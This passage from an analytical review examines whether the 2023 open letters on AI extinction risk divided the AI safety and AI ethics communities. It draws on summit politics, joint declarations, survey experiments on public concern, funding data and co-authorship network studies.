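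The lists show that the two camps were not completely separate in 2023, but they don't show whether the divide was growing or shrinking. Nobody circulated comparable texts in 2021 or 2022, so there is no earlier overlap to compare with these 21 people. They might be what remained of a larger group that the quarrel had reduced, or the start of a new one.

### Objections to the UK summit

The argument reached government when Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, which focused on the most advanced models. Two days before it opened, more than a hundred organisations and individuals sent the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, an open letter of protest organised by the Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and the campaign group Connected by Data. The signatories complained that the government had shut out the communities and workers most affected by AI,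 and that a closed event was concentrating on remote existential risks from systems built by the same companies that wanted to shape the rules. They asked for a wider range of people to have a say, and for action on harms such as dismissal by algorithm and unfair profiling of loan applicants.

This was a practical version of the distraction hypothesis. Unlike public concern, an invitation list has a fixed number of places, so a seat given to an AI company is one that a trade union does not get. Someone could therefore take the risk of extinction seriously and still object that warehouse workers should be in the room.

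In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged the present harms that the protesters had raised, listing fairness, accountability, bias and privacy among the matters governments needed to address. But the protesters had little control over the agenda, and the declaration focused mostly on "frontier" models, which the signatories warned could cause serious or even catastrophic harm.

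The US vice-president, Kamala Harris, took their side. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, quotes her asking, about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, "is that not existential for her?" Meredith Whittaker had made almost the same reply to Geoffrey Hinton six months earlier. One speech is little evidence of where governments spent their money, but Harris's use of a summit on advanced AI to discuss present harms makes it hard to argue that talk of extinction had driven them out of high politics.

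Wang focuses on the word "safety", which he calls a "boundary object", meaning an idea loose enough for different groups to cooperate around it without agreeing on a definition. President Biden's executive order on AI, for example, used the word to cover civil rights and job disruption as well as biological weapons. Wang also sees a drawback to this looseness. People who cooperate under a shared word may later find that they wanted different laws. A model could satisfy SB 1047, California's proposed law on catastrophic harm, and still fail the standard in the White House's earlier *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which addressed discrimination and other failures in ordinary use.

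### Joint work on evidence and policy

Some cooperation had begun before the summit. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice published a joint letter calling for three US policies to address both current and future harms from AI. Encode Justice is a youth organisation that grew out of a 2020 campaign against risk-scoring software in California's courts, the kind of system Crawford and Calo had written about in 2016. The letter's title listed licensing first, a policy that critics of the largest companies had reason to distrust. Still, a group that began by opposing algorithmic injustice worked with the Future of Life Institute only seven months after the institute released the pause letter.

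The most substantial joint work came out of the Bletchley summit, where governments commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Raji, Nelson and Narayanan contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Narayanan had publicly opposed the extinction statement. Gebru and Bender did not contribute to the edition.

Contributing to a report of this kind takes more than signing an open letter, because contributors have to go through the same evidence and agree on wording. They covered bias, privacy and effects on jobs alongside cyberattacks and loss of control. They agreed on which risks deserved study and on what the research had found so far, but they recorded wide disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control was. They did not settle that question, and many of the other disagreements rest on it, according to Bristow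 and colleagues. The report is the strongest single example against the claim that the letters made cooperation impossible. However, it has government backing and a prestigious chair, and researchers who would accept an invitation to join such a project might never start one together on their own.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI has both fields in its name. It is led by Stuart Russell, who had signed the pause letter, and it held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. The association gives people from both fields a place to meet, which their separate conferences and forums had not done. Its name and programme are poor evidence of how many ethics researchers feel that they belong in it.

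Cooperation on a single policy is easier. In 2025, for example, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. The AI Now Institute and the Future of Life Institute both opposed the ban, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. States had passed or were considering laws on deepfakes, discrimination by automated systems and catastrophic harm from the largest models, so each institute had its own reasons to oppose the ban, and the two did not need to agree about risk.

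### From superintelligence to "pro-human" AI

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from left and right. By August 2026, 134,015 people had signed.

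Hinton and Bengio signed again. This time the organisers warned of economic upheaval and threats to civil liberties as well as extinction, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Similar warnings in the pause letter had not satisfied its critics. The breadth that the Center praised was also mostly political and religious, and agreement between a bishop and a conservative broadcaster on a ban does not necessarily bring the two groups of researchers closer together.

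A better test came in March 2026 with the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which a coalition had drafted in New Orleans that January. According to the newspaper Dawn, Whittaker, Bengio and Russell all endorsed it. In 2023 Whittaker had mocked the extinction statement "as tech leaders overpromising their product", according to the AI Now Institute's *AI risks leading humanity to extinction experts warn*.

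The difference between the two texts probably explains more than any change in Whittaker's views. The declaration opens by describing a race to replace people as creators, carers and workers, "concentrating ever more power in unaccountable institutions and their machines". That concentration of power had been her main complaint since 2023. The declaration also condemns an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. Gebru and Émile Torres had made a similar charge against people around the Future of Life Institute, and by 2026 the institute was publishing a version of it.

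The other endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* were just as varied. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. The Project Liberty Institute signed for the "animating vision" and noted that some provisions on liability and competition would need more work. Whittaker may have had reservations too. Her endorsement shows that a leading critic of the 2023 letters would side with Bengio and Russell on the power of AI companies, but not that she now expects AI to escape human control.

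Whittaker, Bengio and Russell could all endorse a declaration without working together. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a safety field that still has separate institutions. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. Some researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers from safety programmes ignore the mainstream conferences and rediscover existing methods. Their complaint is about academic computer science in general, but the same habits would keep safety researchers away from AI ethics.

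Krueger, who signed both letters and the FAccT statement, once asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues. Some said they did not know how to write such papers or were too busy. Another answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." None of these reasons involves hostility, and ending the public quarrel would not remove them.

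## Experiments on public concern and measurements of research collaboration

The simplest form of the distraction hypothesis is that warnings of extinction make the public care less about biased algorithms or lost jobs. Signatures and coalitions can't test this because they show only what a few hundred prominent people were willing to endorse. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested it on 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned what each person read, so the release of ChatGPT cannot explain differences between their groups.

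### What extinction headlines did to readers

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, on one of three topics: AI's existential risks, its immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups.

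Participants in the first study then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various problems. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this "capability" question mixed up how likely a problem was with how bad it would be. So in the second study they asked participants to rate separately, from 1 to 10, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third study used all three measures.

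The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. If they also distracted readers from immediate risks, ratings of those risks should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
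| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance, so they adjusted them upwards. After the adjustment, only the effect in the first row is clearly different from zero, and it is the opposite of what distraction would produce.

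In Study 2, the perceived impact of immediate risks fell by 0.42 points, which was just short of statistical significance. That fall is larger than the 0.31 points by which the headlines raised the capability rating for existential risk on the same ten-point scale in Study 3. If the experiments had stopped at Study 2, a critic of the letters could fairly have cited the result. But in Study 3, which had 1,800 more participants, the effect was +0.11. The coefficient and its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2. Study 3 differed from Study 2 in having no British participants and in asking everyone to rate every statement instead of one per category. A fall among British readers alone remains possible, but chance is a simpler explanation.

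So reading a few headlines about extinction does not make people noticeably less worried about present harms. The paper's title makes a broader claim. Participants answered straight after reading, and months of repeated coverage might have a different effect. By 2024 the control group had also lived through a year of news about AI and extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of additional exposure. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk a nine, whereas legislatures and foundations have to divide limited committee time and money between them.

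Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce alertness to present ones. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The experiments also provide no evidence about relations between safety and ethics researchers.

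Extinction risk may in any case attract less public concern than immediate harms do. In Study 3, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, even when they had just read about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages and concluded that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern, while messages about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. Some of these researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they have a practical interest in knowing which messages fail.

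### Where attention and money went

The evidence about how the letters affected legislators and funders is weaker, because researchers can't randomly assign which of them were exposed to the letters. The suggestive evidence that Swoboda and colleagues cite against the claim that extinction risk distracts from present harms is mostly search data, follower counts and grants from 2022 and 2023.

After the surge of news about extinction in spring 2023, Google searches for Meredith Whittaker, Deborah Raji and the AI Now Institute were higher than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the surge. Searches for Emily Bender fell very slightly. A simple statistical model of searches since January 2022 linked growing interest in existential risk to more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and fewer for copyright, but showed no clear effect for most other topics. Whittaker, Bender and Arvind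 Narayanan also gained Twitter followers unusually fast around that time.

Grants to AI ethics groups also continued. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. It gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, after an earlier grant of $1 million over three years. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced that they would spend more than $200 million on work that included addressing present harms.

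These numbers make a sudden collapse in support for AI ethics implausible, but we can't conclude much more from them. The search model adjusts for general interest in AI and assumes that no other hidden cause drives searches for both sides. A public quarrel is such a cause, because people look up those involved. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so the awards of August 2023 may reflect decisions made before the letters. The recipients were also among the best-known organisations in the field, and a less famous group might have had a harder year that nobody recorded.

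*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted news articles from around the world by the kind of harm they discussed. Existential risks did not dominate the coverage, making up 7.24% of the sample, compared with 13.6% for privacy and 13.0% for discrimination and bias. They still received far more coverage than environmental risks, another long-standing concern in AI ethics, which made up 1.86%.

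American state legislators seem to have been even less distracted by talk of extinction. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared state committees' reports on AI with research on human–computer interaction and related subjects. Misinformation appeared in 44% of the committee reports, and excessive reliance on AI in 27%. None of the reports discussed AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, a risk that 48% of the research papers mentioned. If talk of extinction had strongly influenced these legislators, their reports would be expected to discuss that risk. Safety researchers could reasonably complain that it was neglected. However, these findings cover only state committees, and the Bletchley summit's focus on the most advanced models shows that a national government could choose differently.

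Unlike the figures for the news and the state committees, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) includes a measurement from before the letters. It reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023, around when the extinction statement came out. The share who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. Across the two surveys, 80% supported stricter data privacy rules and 52% supported auditing hiring systems for bias.

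An official who had decided that only extinction mattered would be unlikely to have supported bias audits. But Hatz and colleagues combined the policy figures for both years, so the figures do not show whether support for audits rose or fell. They also acknowledge that they cannot rule out other influences, and ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The survey fits Häggström's picture of a growing total better than a fixed one, but it does not show what caused the growth.

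### Who writes papers with whom

A divide between researchers should be visible in whom they work with. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 216 keywords associated with safety or ethics, then used a language model to discard papers on other topics, which left 6,442. They built a network linking people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection.

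Roytburg and Miller's main measure is homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group. If a network has ten links, and five join two safety researchers, three join two ethics researchers, and two join a safety researcher with an ethics researcher, then eight links stay inside a field and homophily is 80%. If researchers picked co-authors without regard to field, two groups of similar size would have homophily of about 50%. Roytburg and Miller measured 83.1%.

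Roytburg and Miller also counted the co-authorship steps between researchers. A co-author is one step away, and a co-author's co-author is two. Of the pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected within five steps. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random and left the co-authorship links unchanged, the figure was 21.5%.

| Share of pairs connected | Safety with safety | Ethics with ethics | Safety with ethics |
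|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Within 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Within 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

These figures are weaker evidence of a divide than 83.1% suggests. At five steps, an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be connected to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. AI ethics is a loosely connected field, with lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists who may never write together, and this lowers every figure that involves it. By seven steps, the difference between cross-field pairs and the average pair within a field is no longer statistically significant.

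Roytburg and Miller also call the connection between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths across it. But when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the same people still lie on 52.9% of the paths. Most of that concentration comes from a few academics having a great many co-authors, and a small part has to do with safety and ethics.

The classification of authors causes more problems. Roytburg and Miller labelled a person "pure" safety or "pure" ethics only if every matching keyword in that person's papers came from one list. They labelled everyone else "mixed", including 51% of the authors with two or more papers. The 83.1% figure for links within a field appears to exclude these mixed authors. Among links that involve a safety author, 73.5% go to another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2%. For every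 100 links within safety, those percentages imply about 36 links between the fields and 77 within ethics. That puts 177 of 213 links, or 83.1%, inside a field, which leaves no room for links to mixed authors.

If so, the headline figure measures how rarely specialists in the two fields work together, after excluding the mixed authors, who make up half the network. Counting these 2,328 people as bridges would make the divide look much smaller, but might understate it. The safety list includes common words such as "testing" and "validation", and the ethics list includes "copyright" and "transparency", so a fairness researcher who validates a method could be counted as a bridge without having worked on AI safety. Prolific authors also have more chances to use a word from the other list. Any estimate of the divide therefore depends heavily on how the mixed authors are classified.

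The bigger problem in judging whether the letters deepened the divide is that Roytburg and Miller put all six years into one network. About a third of the papers appeared from 2020 to 2022 and nearly half in 2024 and 2025. The 83.1% average could result whether homophily rose steeply, stayed level or fell after 2023. They have released their data, so somebody could calculate the figure for each year, allowing for the delay between starting a project and publishing it. Roytburg and Miller do not blame the letters for the divide, and they list support for the proposed pause among the signs that the two communities agree.

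### What the papers say about the other field

Researchers who never write together might still read, praise or attack one another. To look for this, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model grade each of the 3,555 papers in the latest version of their study from 1 to 4 on engagement, meaning how directly the paper addresses the other field's positions. A second grade, for integration, measured how far the paper brings the two fields' concerns together.

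By these grades, 95.4% of the papers barely engage with the other field. Of the remaining 163, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh class 32 as "radical confrontation" because they address the other field directly but do little to combine its concerns with their own. These are 26 ethics papers (1.48% of all ethics papers) and 6 safety papers (0.34% of all safety papers). Another 59, including 38 safety papers, also address the other field's positions but look for common ground. The other 72 present the two fields' concerns side by side without discussing the disagreement.

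Bridging papers outnumber confrontational ones by almost two to one. The imbalance between the fields resembles the imbalance among the signatures. Confrontational and bridging papers tend to discuss the same topics. About 44% of each group discuss how to think about catastrophic risk, roughly twice the share among papers that only present concerns side by side.

The grades call for some caution. A human check of 272 papers produced agreement scores (Cohen's kappa) of 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These scores are respectable for this kind of judgement, but small errors matter when a category is so rare. If the model had misclassified just 1% of the disengaged papers as confrontational, those errors alone would have exceeded the 32 papers now in that group. It is safe to conclude that open confrontation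 is rare, but the fourfold difference between the fields is less certain because it depends on 26 papers in one and 6 in the other.

The label is also harsher than the test justifies, because a fair critique of AI safety would score high on engagement and could score low on integration. Some of the 32 may therefore not be hostile. The collection may also miss some hostility, since it leaves out blogs and social media, where much of the quarrel took place. Reviewers and editors remove insults from papers, and researchers who despise the other field can avoid citing it.

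Papers in the two fields have become more similar over time, mainly because safety papers became more like the typical ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured this with a program that converts each title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and compared the fields year by year. This is the only one of these research measurements with a yearly trend, and it is evidence against the idea that the fields' subjects are drifting apart. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that the recent part of the rise may come from AI writing tools, which make scientific prose more uniform. Comparing both fields with an unrelated one would help distinguish a shared style from shared interests.

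Some of the shared interest is real. Ethics researchers have begun to study jailbreaking (using prompts to get around a model's safeguards), which was once mostly a safety topic. Researchers in both fields also worry about tests that don't measure what they are supposed to. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote an ethics paper complaining that many AI benchmarks lack a definition of what they are meant to measure. They pair it with a safety paper on probes, tools that read a model's internal activity to find out whether it represents a sentence as true. The probes might instead be detecting whether the sentence contains a "not".

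These two papers make nearly the same point, and a pair like them could add to all three findings. Their shared subject makes the two fields' texts more similar. If each team recruits its co-authors from its own field, homophily rises too. And unless one of the papers discusses the other field's positions, both count as disengaged, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh told the model not to treat a shared topic alone as engagement. All of this can happen without the researchers disliking each other. Since 2022 both fields have had the same chatbots to study but have kept their own conferences, funders and reading lists. A safety team at a company and an ethics team at a university can find the same flaw in the same model and never hear of each other's work.
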